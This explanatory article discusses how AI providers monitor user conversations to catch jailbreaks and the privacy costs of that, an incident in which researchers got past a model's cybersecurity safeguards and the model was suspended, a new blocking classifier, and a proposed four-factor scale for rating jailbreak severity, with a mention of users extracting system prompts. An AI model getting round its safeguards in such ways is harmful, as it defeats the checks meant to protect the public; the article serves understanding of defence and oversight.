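To catch jailbreaks, a provider has to monitor everyone's conversations, including those of people who have never tried one. Most of the checking is automatic, but staff may read a conversation after a filter flags it. They could therefore read someone's harmless Dungeons & Dragons game because it set off a filter.

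Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find such monitoring invasive and that a company could misuse it. Anthropic responds by limiting who can see the results, keeping as little data as possible and publishing how the system works. It also argues that finding the filters' mistakes lets it interfere less with legitimate use. These precautions are sensible, but users have to trust Anthropic to follow them.

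Businesses have more bargaining power. Anthropic keeps conversations with Mythos for 30 days by default to check them for misuse, but some customers have agreements that it will store nothing. It is developing a system that runs the checks on data stored on the customer's own computers. Until that is ready, eligible customers in the cybersecurity programme who already have such an agreement can keep it when they use Mythos 5.2.

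### Jailbreaks that do little harm

Providers can also put a lot of effort into jailbreaks that hardly matter. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted exports of the model because Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on July 1, after 19 days.

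Anthropic maintains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work. It reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one attack demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests than before.

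Anthropic has since proposed a scale for deciding which jailbreaks deserve an urgent response, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to use
- how easily someone could find it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

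Some rule-testing falls outside the scale. Users often try to make Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives it. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent this and publishes the instructions itself. A jailbreak that produces only an erotic story would also score 0, since it gives a hacker nothing new.
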